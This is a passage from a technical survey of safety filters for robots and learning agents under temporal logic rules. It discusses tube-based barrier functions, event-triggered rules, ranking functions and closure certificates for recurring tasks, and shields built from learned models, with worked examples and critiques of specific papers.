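The robot must choose a moment in the first 15 seconds and be at the charger throughout the period from two to ten seconds after that moment. The inner set is |x| ≤ 3 because the robot must be able to reach the charger within two seconds. The outer set is |x| ≤ 18 because the robot has 15 seconds to enter the inner set.

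The designer then builds one barrier for each temporal operator. Here the first barrier brings the robot into |x| ≤ 3 by second 15. The second brings it to the charger within another two seconds and holds it there for eight seconds. At the start, the filter must use the latest possible stay, from second 17 to second 25. If the robot enters |x| ≤ 3 at second 5, the filter moves the stay to seconds 7 to 15 by shifting the second barrier in time, without recomputing it.

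So the designer no longer has to fix the time of an "eventually" task, which the 2019 construction required. The update can interfere with a learning agent, though, because it fixes the start time as soon as the robot enters the inner set. An agent that was only driving past the charger at second 5 then has to stop and stay there.

The main theorem guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula if it starts in the outermost set and the online program always has a solution. Yu and colleagues can guarantee a solution for control-affine systems when no two barriers are active at the same time. Barriers that are active at the same time may conflict, as in the previous section.

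Computing the sets can also be difficult. The tree stays small, because a formula with K operators needs at most 3K + 1 nodes. But finding the states from which a nonlinear system can reach a target is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm solves every case, so engineers use numerical approximations. The researchers tested their method on a robot that sets its own velocity and on a unicycle model, which can only drive along its heading and turn.

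Before it builds the tree, the method simplifies the formula in ways that make the filter stricter. It replaces "until" with an "always" over the whole window. A robot that must crawl until it reaches the loading bay exit, within 20 seconds, would have to crawl for all 20 seconds even if it reached the exit after five. The method also moves every "or" to the outside of the formula. "Always be in one of the two bays" becomes "always be in the first bay or always be in the second", so the robot can't change bays. In Yu and colleagues' version, the designer picks the alternative before the robot starts.

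The charging rule shows a bigger restriction: the tree gives each set a single unbroken time interval. In G[0,210] F[0,90] charger, the "always" makes this interval 210 seconds long, and the "eventually" can delay it by at most 90 seconds. The robot therefore has to reach the charger by second 90 and park there for 210 seconds, which satisfies the rule but leaves no time for other work. Charging briefly at seconds 90, 180 and 270 would also satisfy the rule, but the tree rejects it. This is a counterexample to Yu and colleagues' claim that the tree and the formula are equivalent when the formula has no "until" and no "or" inside "always". The filter remains sound because any trajectory that satisfies the tree also satisfies the formula.

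In *An Operator-Based Approach to STL*, Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026) acknowledge that the tree method can be conservative. They also say that earlier reachability methods could not express repeated visits, except for one method for linear systems that handles a single level of repetition.

Rousseas and Dimarogonas's own approach starts with a value function for each elementary statement h ≥ 0, which gives the highest value of h that the system can still reach in the time left. For G[1,3] (h ≥ 0), they shift this function so that the time left reaches zero at second 1, and then require h ≥ 0 until second 3. For "eventually", the window is a single moment set by a free parameter. Nested formulas combine such windows. They claim conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for formulas with several levels of nesting, which would remove the tree's conservatism. However, computing the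 value functions for general nonlinear systems remains an open problem.

### Tubes around a planned path

Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic*, make the broadest claim. They compute a tube, which is a ball that moves through the state space and changes size over time. The tube is built so that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula, and a barrier function then keeps the system in the tube.

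The designer chooses the general form of the ball's centre c(t) and radius r(t), for instance polynomials in time, and an optimisation finds the coefficients. It minimises a number η subject to two constraints:

r_d − r(t) ≤ η at every time t, and
−ρ(x) ≤ η for every trajectory x in the tube.

Here r_d is a minimum radius that the designer sets, and ρ is the robustness of the formula. If the best value η* is −0.3, the radius exceeds r_d by at least 0.3 and every trajectory satisfies the formula with a margin of at least 0.3.

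There are infinitely many times and trajectories, so the solver checks only a finite sample. The samples cover times and positions in the tube densely enough that every combination lies within a distance ε of one of them. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the constraints can change between samples. The tube passes the test if

η* + Lε < 0.

With L = 4 and ε = 0.05, for example, the margin could shrink by 0.2 between samples, so η* = −0.3 is enough. With ε = 0.1 it could shrink by 0.4, and the designer would need finer sampling or a better tube. But halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 16 for a tube in the plane and by about 32 for one in three dimensions.

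The barrier follows directly from the tube:

b(x,t) = 1 − ‖x − c(t)‖²/r(t)².

It equals 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge, and the usual quadratic program keeps it non-negative.

Das and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a goal, and a quadrotor that circled a building for 50 seconds and visited three regions in turn. They also compared computation times on four smaller tasks. The nested tasks require five-second stays that begin within ten seconds, and the simple tasks require only visits within ten seconds.

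| Method | Nested, two stays | Nested, one stay | Simple, two visits | Simple, one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube with barrier | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Earlier tube with rectangular cross-section | 4.93 | 8.74 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 46.1 | 84.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Model predictive control | 52.4 | 101.3 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Barriers by Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019) | not applicable | not applicable | 3.8 | 3.9 |
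| Funnel control | not applicable | not applicable | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The new method was at least nine times as fast as any alternative on the nested tasks, but slower than funnel control on the simple ones. Funnel control keeps the formula's robustness within bounds that tighten over time. The comparison did not measure how much freedom each method would leave a learning agent.

The claim to cover all of STL has a sound basis. Suppose a smooth path satisfies a formula with robustness ρ₀ > 0. Das and colleagues use the fact that robustness is Lipschitz continuous with some constant L_ρ, so a trajectory that stays within distance r of the path has robustness at least ρ₀ − L_ρr. Every trajectory inside a tube of radius less than ρ₀/L_ρ around the path therefore satisfies the formula, however deeply its operators are nested, and the problem reduces to finding one smooth path with positive robustness.

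Relying on one path seriously limits a filter, because the optimisation settles every choice before the robot starts. If the formula offers a choice of two regions, the tube leads to one of them. Under the charging rule, the tube reaches the charger at fixed times. An agent could move within the tube but could not take a different route, even when many others satisfy the formula. The method handles many formulas but permits only a small part of the winning region for each.

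The proof that the sampled tube is correct also has a gap, because it considers only trajectories that keep the same relative position in the tube, such as halfway between the centre and the left edge. For example, suppose a robot on a track must satisfy either x ≥ −0.2 for a full ten seconds or x ≤ 0.2 for a full ten seconds, and the tube covers −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 throughout. A robot that stands still anywhere in the tube satisfies at least one alternative with a margin of at least 0.2, so the tube passes the test if the samples are dense enough. But a robot that drives from −0.5 to 0.5 during the ten seconds stays in the tube and violates both. A designer can close the gap by choosing the tube's radius with the Lipschitz argument above, which limits the radius to less than 0.2 in this example.

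The tube is also useful only if the robot can follow it. A tube that is never empty makes b a candidate barrier, but whether b is valid depends on the dynamics and the input bound. Das and colleagues conclude that b is valid because the tube is never empty, yet neither the optimisation nor the quadratic program includes an input bound. In the quadrotor task, the vehicle has at most seven seconds to travel the roughly 12.4 units between the first and second regions, which requires an average speed of almost 1.8 units per second. The optimisation would return the same tube for a slower vehicle. They list input constraints as future work. Members of the same group have also used tubes for systems with unknown dynamics, but for a narrower set of tasks.

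### Rules triggered by outside events

A tube computed in advance is of little use if the robot has to respond to an alarm that may sound at any moment. *Event-based STL* adds such events to the logic. Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2020), in *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks*, give the example

G(alarm → F[0,10] (D < 1)),

where D is the robot's distance from the point (5, 5). Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot must come within one unit of that point within ten time steps.

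Their method first removes the time windows and translates the remaining LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine for infinite sequences that accepts a run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. In the alarm example, the automaton is in an accepting state as long as no alarm is outstanding. An alarm moves it to a waiting state, where it stays until the robot reaches the point.

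At run time, the controller reads the current events and looks for the shortest path to an accepting state that the automaton can visit forever. The next transition on that path determines which barriers to switch on. Each barrier starts from the robot's position at that moment. If the robot is at the origin when the alarm sounds, D is 7.07, and s steps later the barrier is

b = 7.07 − 0.607s − D.

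The permitted distance falls steadily to one unit over ten steps. Since b is zero when the alarm sounds, the robot has to set off immediately. At its top speed of one unit per step, it would need only about six steps, so a filter based on the time to spare could have let the agent finish other work first.

Gundana and Kress-Gazit simulated four robots that had to visit different places, avoid each other and respond to two kinds of events. The automaton had 281 states and 21,121 transitions and took 75 seconds to compute. With 14 barriers, the controllers for all four robots needed about 0.07 seconds per step, within the 0.1 seconds available. They also ran the method on two physical robots. In one run, an alarm sounded about 17 seconds in, after the first robot had completed its initial visit, and the robots completed all their tasks.

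Before that run, the software had warned that an earlier alarm could cause a conflict by giving the first robot two targets at once. It finds such conflicts by checking whether the target regions of simultaneously active barriers overlap. During execution, it compares the distance to each target with the distance the robot can still cover. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robots stop and the software reports this to the user.

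Gundana and Kress-Gazit state that their method is not complete and cannot guarantee success in advance. For example, a robot with two targets in opposite directions may stop even though it could visit one after the other. They suggest that ordering tasks by priority might help. Sequential barriers provide such an order for tasks known in advance. Gundana and Kress-Gazit's logic also permits nesting only through implications, as in "after event A, respond to every event B within ten steps", and does not include the charging rule.

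The method does not guarantee even the alarm rule, because it imposes no constraint before the alarm sounds. A robot with a top speed of one unit per step may be 15 units from the point by then, and no filter can bring it back in time. The missing condition, given in the section on shields, is that the robot must already be in the new state's safe set whenever the automaton changes state. The alarm can sound at any moment, so the robot must always stay within 11 units of the point, and the static barrier 11 − D enforces this. A shield would find the same region by solving a game in which the environment controls when the alarm sounds.

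## Tasks that must recur forever

The charging rule in the last section gave the robot 90 seconds for each visit and stopped applying after 210 seconds. Some tasks have neither limit. A patrol robot may have to visit stations A and B again and again for as long as it runs. In LTL, this is

G F A ∧ G F B.

G F A means that at every step another visit to A still lies ahead, so the visits never stop.

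Visiting both A and B again and again forever is a liveness property, so a filter that only keeps the robot inside a set cannot enforce it. On a track from x = −10 to x = 10, with A at the left end and B at the right end, the robot could stay inside the set by parking at x = 0 forever. Shrinking the set does not help, because it must contain the states between A and B, and the robot can stop in any of them.

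Enforcing recurrence also requires a measure of progress, usually called a ranking function. Suppose V(x) is never negative and falls by at least ξ > 0 in every step that starts outside A. If V is 12 and ξ is 0.5, the robot reaches A within 24 steps. V may rise again in steps that start inside A, and the same argument then bounds the time until the next visit. The decrease needs a fixed minimum because a robot that halves its distance to A in every step keeps getting closer but never arrives.

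### Splitting an accepting run into steps

A designer can obtain such a measure by deciding in advance how the robot will satisfy the rule. If the automaton for an LTL formula accepts at least one infinite sequence of events, it also accepts one that has a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. For the patrol robot, the cycle is "reach A, then reach B". The infinite task then reduces to a finite list of steps of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one".

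*Control Barrier Functions for Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2020) assigns a time interval to each automaton transition on the chosen run. The intervals for the cycle repeat with a fixed period. Within each interval, the robot must satisfy the condition for staying in the current automaton state until it triggers the transition, and then satisfy the new condition until the interval ends. A robot that reaches A early therefore has to wait there.

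An ordinary barrier keeps a robot in a set it already occupies. To bring the robot into a new set by a deadline, Niu and Clark use a second type of barrier, which must satisfy

b' ≥ −γ·sgn(b)·|b|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1,

where sgn(b) is the sign of b. Outside the set b is negative, so the condition forces it to rise. It reaches zero after at most |b|^(1−ρ)/(γ(1−ρ)) seconds. From b = −4, with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this takes four seconds. With ρ = 1, b could approach zero without ever reaching it. The formula for the remaining time is itself a ranking function, since its value falls by at least one second per second until the robot arrives.

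This guarantee holds only if the quadratic program has a solution at every step. In the simulation, two robots that set their own velocities had to reach different regions, avoid an obstacle and stay close to each other. An earlier barrier method's quadratic program had no solution for this task, but the new method completed it. However, the simulation did not test a recurring visit. The repeating part of the chosen run is a single automaton state, in which the robots have already made their two visits and only have to keep avoiding the obstacle and stay close.

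The steps can also share one function. Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2018), in *A hybrid barrier certificate approach to satisfy linear temporal logic specifications*, use

B = d + λU

for linear systems without input limits. Here d is the number of automaton transitions left before an accepting state, and U measures how far the system is from the region it is currently heading for. U falls while the system moves. On arrival, U may jump up because the next region is farther away, but d drops by at least one. If U can jump by at most 50, any λ below 0.02 ensures that B still falls. The simulated system had four agents in a plane, with eight state variables in total, and λ was 0.0172.

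Unlike a fixed run, this function covers several routes through the automaton. But it applies only to co-safe formulas, which a finite sequence of events can satisfy permanently. It proves that the agents reach an accepting state but measures nothing after that. The model also registers entry to a region only when the system is heading there. A robot on its way to the badge scanner could drive through the laboratory without changing the automaton's state, so a designer would have to separately enforce the rule that the robot stay out of the laboratory until it reaches the scanner.

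### Chaining the steps under an input bound

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls*, build the input bound into each step. Every step has a goal set and a forbidden set. Its winning region contains the states from which some controller within the input bound reaches the goal and avoids the forbidden set on the way. The steps fit together if

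goal set of step m ⊆ winning region of step m + 1.

The last goal set in the cycle must also lie in the winning region of the first step, so that finitely many checks are enough to show that the cycle can repeat forever.

Goal sets often have to limit speed as well as position. Otherwise the cart from the section on shields could complete the step "reach A" while moving too fast to stop before the wall.

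The theorem by Zhou and colleagues includes the return from the last step to the first, but their published algorithm checks only neighbouring steps in the list. A designer has to add the missing check, because without it the robot may finish one lap and be unable to start the next.

For each step, Zhou and colleagues construct a Lyapunov-barrier function W. It is zero at the centre of the goal and at most 1 exactly on the safe set. Everywhere else in the safe set, some permitted input makes it fall. The robot therefore cannot cross the edge, where W = 1, and it keeps approaching the goal. The designer combines a Lyapunov function V with an obstacle function h, which is at most 1 in safe states:

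W = (1 − β)V + βh.

The weight β is 0 well inside the safe set and rises smoothly to 1 at its edge. Near the edge, a single input must lower both V and h. A solver for formulas over the real numbers can verify this condition and the input bound. The controller is then an explicit formula, so the robot need not solve a quadratic program.

A single W cannot cover all the space around an obstacle, because its gradient would be zero somewhere. This typically happens behind the obstacle, as in the 2019 example by Lindemann and Dimarogonas. The certified region therefore has to leave a gap, and the designer may need intermediate goals to guide the robot around the obstacle.

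The largest test simulated a robot with three state variables (its position and heading) moving among nine obstacles. The robot had to travel from a processing station to two destinations in turn, picking up a key before each gate, and repeat this 16-step cycle forever. In runs from 20 starting states, the controller took 0.63 milliseconds per control step, while a controller based on quadratic programs took 2.6 milliseconds and used about six times as much control energy per step.

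Zhou and colleagues then flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor in two dimensions. It had to visit one region once and two others repeatedly while avoiding three obstacles. They planned the path for a point whose velocity can be set directly, up to 0.3 in each direction, and the quadrotor's standard controller followed that path. The quadrotor completed the sequence of visits. However, the formal guarantee covers the point but not the quadrotor, whose momentum the plan ignores.

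### The cost of committing to one run

The patrol rule allows the robot to visit A three times before it goes to B, but a fixed cycle does not. The cycle also does not count a visit to B if the robot crosses B on its way to A. As with the tubes in the last section, the designer makes every choice between regions in advance. For a rule such as G(request → F answer), the designer cannot fix the sequence of events, because it depends on when the requests arrive.

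Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is incomplete. It can fail because the chosen cycle is impossible while another would work, or because the search misses a suitable W.

These methods produce controllers that would replace a learning agent. An engineer could turn them into a filter by letting the agent act freely as long as W ≤ 1, but the agent could then put off the current step forever. If the filter instead makes W fall all the time, the agent must constantly head for the next goal. A usable filter needs something in between, such as a time allowance for each step.

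### Ranking functions and closure certificates

A certificate can instead cover all trajectories of a system at once, without a chosen run. Most of this work assumes that time advances in discrete steps and that the dynamics are known. The simplest certificate for recurrence is a Büchi ranking function. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, state its conditions, which come from earlier work on verifying programs. Let x⁺ be the state after x. For some η > 0 and λ ≥ 0, the function V must satisfy

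V(x) ≥ 0 in every initial state,
V(x⁺) ≥ λV(x) in every state, and
V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − η in every state outside the target where V(x) ≥ 0.

The first two conditions keep V non-negative along every trajectory. The third makes V decrease whenever the trajectory is outside the target. If a trajectory never returned to the target, V would eventually drop below zero, which the first two conditions rule out.

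If it is hard to find one V that falls everywhere, a proof can split the states into parts and give each its own ranking function, but it must then consider longer stretches of the trajectory, because considering only single steps is unsound. For example, a system that alternates between states 0 and 1 makes two kinds of step, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Neither kind can occur twice in a row, so each has its own ranking function, but together they go on forever. The proof therefore also has to consider the two steps that lead from 0 back to 0.

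Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Closure Certificates*, therefore use a function T(x,y) of two states, which must be non-negative whenever the system can get from x to y in one or more steps. The first two conditions ensure this:

T(x, x⁺) ≥ 0, and
if T(x⁺, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

To show that the system visits a set only finitely often, T must be bounded and satisfy a third condition. For every initial state x₀ and any y and z in the set,

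if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ.

Each visit thus uses up at least ξ.

A room starts x₀ = 10 degrees too warm, and the excess halves every minute. To show that the excess is one degree or more only finitely often, let T(x,y) = y if y ≤ x/2, and −1 otherwise. Call each minute when the excess y is at least 1 a visit. Since y at least halves between visits, each later visit lowers T(x₀, y) by at least 0.5. After the first minute, T(x₀, y) is 5, so the certificate allows at most eleven visits after the start. The actual number is three (at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 degrees).

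To check an LTL rule, the engineer builds an automaton for the rule's negation and shows that the product system visits its accepting states only finitely often. The barrier methods from the section on shields instead cut every path to an accepting state, so they fail on a system that visits such a state a few times and never again, even though that system satisfies the rule. Murali and colleagues prove that a closure certificate exists whenever the path-cutting method succeeds.

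Certificates over pairs of states take more computation to find than barrier functions because they have twice as many variables. Engineers often search for polynomials with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For a degree-four polynomial and a system with four state variables, the central matrix has 15 rows for a barrier function and 45 for a closure certificate.

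The case studies were correspondingly small. The search took about 1 hour 50 minutes for a system of two coupled oscillators with two state variables. Another search took 1.5 hours and showed that a heating controller eventually keeps both rooms of a two-room model above 26 degrees. The researchers verified both systems with fixed behaviour, so there was no input to choose.

### Certificates that choose the input

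*Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) extends the method to systems x⁺ = f(x,u). In every state x, at least one input must lead to a next state x⁺ with T(x, x⁺) ≥ 0, and the other conditions apply to every input that does so. The controller may therefore choose any of these inputs, which would leave an agent some freedom.

Suppose a robot returns to its charger after 10 steps, then after 20, then after 30, and so on. It satisfies G F charger, but a bounded ranking function that changes by at least ξ in every step away from the charger cannot account for trips that keep getting longer. Murali and colleagues add a counter for completed visits and let the ranking function and ξ depend on the count. To keep the controller's memory finite, they set a maximum count and keep using the last function once the counter reaches it.

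Combining these conditions covers all ω-regular rules, including every LTL formula. The rule is written as a parity automaton, which assigns a number to each of its states and accepts a run if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. The certificate must show that the product system visits some states only finitely often and others infinitely often. Since the designer does not know in advance which combination will work, the method tries them one after another.

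The search requires polynomial dynamics and sets described by polynomial inequalities. It also replaces the free choice of input with a finite list u₁, …, u_m and requires

μ₁T(x, f(x,u₁)) + … + μ_mT(x, f(x,u_m)) ≥ 0, with all μ_i > 0.

If this sum is non-negative, at least one of its terms is too, so a suitable input exists. The converse fails because one non-negative term may not outweigh several negative ones.

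Murali and colleagues tested the method on an oscillator with two state variables and one input. Cubic polynomials were enough, but the computer ran out of memory for degrees above four. In the first test, the system had to visit one region infinitely often and another only finitely often. The region it had to keep visiting covered six sevenths of the state space, so the system could satisfy the rule by entering that region and staying there. The second test required one condition to hold forever from some point on. Neither test required the system to leave a region and return, as a patrol would.

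Polynomial ranking functions prove recurrence and also bound how long each return to the target takes. On a closed and bounded set of states, every polynomial has a maximum value M. If the polynomial is also non-negative and falls by at least ξ in each step outside the target, the system must return within M/ξ steps. The search for a ranking function therefore yields a deadline without the designer having to specify one.

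Oumer and colleagues try to reduce this burden by using vectors of functions. For safety, the vector B of barrier functions, here non-positive on safe states, must satisfy B(x⁺) ≤ A·B(x) for a matrix A with no negative entries. Suppose a system swaps two numbers p and q at every step, and both must stay at or below 1. Bounding p now doesn't bound it after the next step, when it takes q's value. But if p − 1 and q − 1 are both non-positive now, both will be non-positive after the swap, so safety can be proved using the two functions together but not using either alone.

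Oumer and colleagues apply the same idea to ranking functions and closure certificates, and report that vectors sometimes succeed with lower-degree polynomials and in much less time. The engineer has to fix the matrix A before the search, because otherwise the conditions contain products of unknowns. The method again verifies systems without choosing inputs. They also mention a related generalisation of barrier certificates that uses several functions, based on logical interpolation.

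### Recurring tasks in a shield

The shields by Bloem and colleagues and by Alshiekh and colleagues enforce only safety properties. For a recurring task, the game on the finite model needs a different winning condition, in which the player must reach a target infinitely often.

Suppose a warehouse robot must collect parcels again and again. It can collect them at hatch A in the hall or at hatch B, which leads to a road with no way back. An algorithm first finds all states from which the robot can force a visit to either hatch, and the worst-case number of steps this takes. It then removes B as a target, because a robot at B cannot force another collection, and repeats the calculation for A alone. When there are no more targets to remove, the remaining states are the winning region, and the worst-case number of steps to A is a ranking function on it.

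A shield that made this number fall at every step would leave the agent no time for anything else. A shield could instead give the agent an allowance of, say, 60 steps after each collection. If the agent is 12 steps from A, the shield takes over when 12 steps remain. The allowance may change after every visit and even grow without limit, as long as it is finite each time.

For each state, the shield could also count how often the agent has declined a move closer to A, and force that move once the count reaches a limit. This works even without a clock. Suppose the robot stopped visiting A. Since the model is finite, some states would recur forever, and one of them would be closest to A. The shield would repeatedly force the robot to move closer from that state, so an even closer state would also recur forever, which is a contradiction.

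Both shields sometimes interrupt an agent that would soon have returned to A by itself. No shield can avoid this completely, because it is impossible to tell from a finite history whether the agent would have returned.

The finite model also needs more care than it does for safety. Suppose a designer divides a corridor into one-metre cells, and the robot moves 0.3 metres per step. After a step to the left, the robot may be in the next cell or still in the same one. If the model lets the environment choose between these outcomes, the environment can keep the robot in one cell forever, and the algorithm finds that the robot cannot force a visit to the hatch. The real robot leaves each cell after at most four steps. The designer can fix the model by choosing longer steps or by assuming that a robot that keeps driving left eventually leaves its cell. A ranking function on the continuous position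 needs neither change, since the distance to the hatch falls by 0.3 metres at every step.

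## Shields computed from learned models of continuous systems

Most of the shields described so far start from a hand-written model. If the dynamics are unknown, the model has to be learned from data, which never determine exactly where a machine will be after its next step. An engineer can include that uncertainty in a finite model and then compute the shield much as before. The shield can enforce nearly the same rules, but from fewer states.

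### From recorded steps to a grid

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, work out this route for systems of the form

x⁺ = f(x,a) + v,

where x⁺ is the next state, f is unknown, v is random noise of limited size, and the agent picks the action a from a finite list. Their data are recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state.

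They fit f with Gaussian process regression, which returns a prediction and a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. A neural network first transforms the state to make the predictions more accurate. To bound the model error, they assume that f belongs to a known class of smooth functions and that its norm, roughly how strongly it varies, is at most a known number B. Under these assumptions, each predicted coordinate is within a computable distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The data alone cannot confirm that the norm is at most B. The class of functions is also assumed to be fixed in advance, but the neural network that shapes it is trained on the same data.

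Reed and Lahijanian then divide the state space into cells and add one state for everything outside. For each cell and action, they compute the region where the system could land from anywhere in the cell, and compare it with every target cell, allowing for an error of ε. The transition probability is at most the share of noise values for which the system might land in the target, and at least the share for which it must land there. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities.

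### A cell that is losing until more data arrive

A boat in a channel must not enter a lock before a light turns green. The lock begins at x = 10 metres. In each step, the boat can motor one metre back, idle, or motor one metre forward. A current also carries it forward by an unknown distance that depends on its position. The cells are one metre long, and there is no noise.

Suppose the regression predicts a drift of 0.8 metres everywhere. The error bound is 0.1 metres below x = 8, where the boat has collected data, 0.5 metres between 8 and 9, and 0.9 metres between 9 and 10.

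A boat that starts between 9 and 10 and motors back could still end up at 10.7, so this cell is losing while the light is red. If it starts between 8 and 9, it would land between 7.3 and 9.3. The cell between 8 and 9 is therefore losing too, because the boat might enter the losing cell. The shield has to forbid idling between 7 and 8, because the boat could drift to 8.9.

The boat may still idle between 6 and 7, which takes it as far as 7.9. Suppose the data it collects there reduce the error bound between 8 and 9 to 0.1 metres. Motoring back from that cell now leads to a position between 7.7 and 8.9. The cell therefore becomes winning, and the shield also permits idling between 7 and 8. The last cell before the lock remains losing until its error bound falls below 0.2 metres.

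Once the light is green, the boat may enter the lock, so every cell is winning regardless of the error bounds. The shield's automaton tracks the light, as it tracked the visit to A in the cart example.

### The product and its guarantee

Reed and Lahijanian build an automaton that recognises violations of the rule and combine it with the grid. For each product state, their algorithm computes the highest possible probability of a violation, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the ranges and the worst choices by the agent. It removes every action for which this probability reaches a limit p, then repeats the computation with the remaining actions until no more are removed. If every action in a state reaches the limit, the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest probability of a violation and treats the state as unverified. Their main theorem is that, from a verified state, the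 real system violates the rule with probability below p, whichever remaining actions the agent chooses.

The method accepts rules in safe LTL, a fragment built from "always", "next", "and" and "or". These rules can specify the order of events and set time limits in steps. For example, after an agent visits a place, a rule can forbid it from returning until it has seen a second place or ten steps have passed. With 50,000 cells, a 90-step deadline produces about 4.5 million product states.

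The claim that the algorithm keeps the largest possible set of safe policies is too strong. Suppose an action fails with probability 2% and otherwise leads to a second state, where the agent can choose between an action that fails with probability 4% and one that never fails. With p = 5%, the algorithm allows both actions in the second state. But taking the first action and then the riskier second one fails with probability 5.9%, so the algorithm removes the action in the first state. An agent that took that action and then chose the one that never fails would have failed in only 2% of cases.

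Rules with no time limit pose a more serious problem, because the formulas treat the chance that the error bound is wrong as a new risk at every step. With two state variables and δ = one in a million, the worst-case probability of leaving the permitted area is about two in a million per step. The cumulative probability passes 5% after roughly 26,000 steps and approaches 100% in the long run. The algorithm stops once its values change by less than a set tolerance, so it could miss such a small per-step risk. In reality, the error bound is either right or wrong for the whole run. Since the noise is bounded, an engineer could choose a larger ε that is certain to hold under the assumptions on f, which would remove this risk.

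*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of satisfying a rule separately from the confidence in the learned model. Its method requires noisy samples and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. It produces policies for tasks such as "reach this region while avoiding that one", rather than a shield for another agent.

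### Results in two and six dimensions

Reed and Lahijanian first tested their shield on a simulated system with two state variables, using 1,000 samples for each action and p = 0.05. The most demanding rule required the agent to always avoid obstacles and, if wet, to visit a drying area or wait three steps before charging. The reward zone was in a wet area. The grid model took about 16 minutes to compute, and the shield took 0.8 seconds. They ran the shielded system for 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting points and observed no violation. The agent could still travel back and forth between the reward zone and the charger. Its reward motivated this, since safe LTL cannot require a recurring task.

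The larger test used a flight-approved simulator of an Earth-observing satellite. The model had six state variables: power, wheel speed, three rotation rates and the pointing error relative to the sun. The agent chose among 35 operating modes, such as facing the sun or photographing a target, and each step lasted a minute. The researchers collected 125,000 samples per mode. Their grid had 51,450 cells, or only about six intervals per variable on average. Computing the model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

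The rule required only that the satellite stay safe for the next two steps, which was much simpler than the rule in the first test. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the cells, and in 20.4% it found no action that could. All 1,000 satellites with a shield survived ten orbits of random commands, while all those without one failed well before the end, usually because they ran out of power.

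After one safe minute, the satellite may be in a cell where no action is verified, so a two-step guarantee does not extend to ten orbits. The method supports safe LTL in six dimensions, but when Reed and Lahijanian required the satellite to remain safe forever, the simplest rule with no time limit, the algorithm found no safe action in any cell. They suspect that the six variables omit relevant information, such as the direction in which the wheels spin. The coarse grid may also have contributed.

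### A finite list of inputs

The theory assumes a finite list of actions. Each action can be a complete control law, such as "turn towards the sun", which sends continuously varying commands to the motors, but the agent only chooses between these laws. The method does not cover an agent that can request any torque between −3 and 3 newton metres, whereas the quadratic program of a barrier filter does.

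A designer could round each motor's torque to a fixed set of values. Two motors with ten values each give 100 actions, and the designer has to compute the landing region for every cell and every action. The designer could instead treat a small range of torques as one action. This would keep the inputs continuous, but the landing regions would be larger and more cells would be losing.

### Learning the finite model from experience

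Waga and colleagues learn an automaton directly from the agent's experience, without regression. They arrange all recorded histories in a tree and merge two nodes when what followed one doesn't conflict with what followed the other. If running forward led to a crash after one history, the shield can then forbid running forward after a history merged with it, even if the agent hasn't tried it there.

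Early in training there is little data to reveal a conflict, so the standard algorithm merges too many points and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a sufficiently long continuation. They also treat every action the agent has not yet tried as safe. Reed and Lahijanian instead treat cells with missing data as losing, because the error bounds there are wide.

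This optimism lets the agent explore, but the guarantee holds only once the learned automaton reproduces the real system. Waga and colleagues argue that it eventually will for the actions the shield permits, if the agent tries all of them and its training episodes are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the system responds deterministically once the actions of the agent and the environment are fixed. On a continuous system, however, the shield receives only a discretised observation, and the same action may have different effects from two positions in the same cell.

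In a simulated car race, the car spun out in about 77% fewer training episodes with the shield than without it. In a small grid world with two robots, the shield reduced the number of bad episodes only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controller was slightly less safe than one trained without a shield. The shield added up to two and a half hours to training.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also learn a finite model from recorded histories, but their model allows random outcomes. Their shield enforces a safety rule in LTL over a limited number of steps. It permits an action if its chance of avoiding a violation is at least a set fraction of the safest available action's chance. If that fraction is 0.9 and the safest action has a 60% chance, the shield permits every action with a chance of at least 54%. The first shield permits everything because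 the agent has no data yet.

Some newer shields give firmer guarantees about a finite model, but they do not connect that model to the continuous system. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of possible transition probabilities and combines it with an automaton for a safety formula. It assumes a finite abstraction of the environment is available. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) covers agents that cannot observe their state exactly. One of its tests models a taxiing aircraft with 16 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings, plus a failure state. The guarantee applies to these states, and the paper leaves the error between them and the real aircraft to other methods.

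### Shields that only look ahead

Some methods called shields use no automaton. Model predictive shielding checks a proposed action by simulating one control interval of that action followed by a backup controller. The simulated trajectory must avoid all forbidden states and end in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the system forever. At 4 m/s, the robot from the wall example needs four metres to stop. If it first holds its speed for half a second, it travels another two metres, so the shield permits this only if the wall is at least six metres away.

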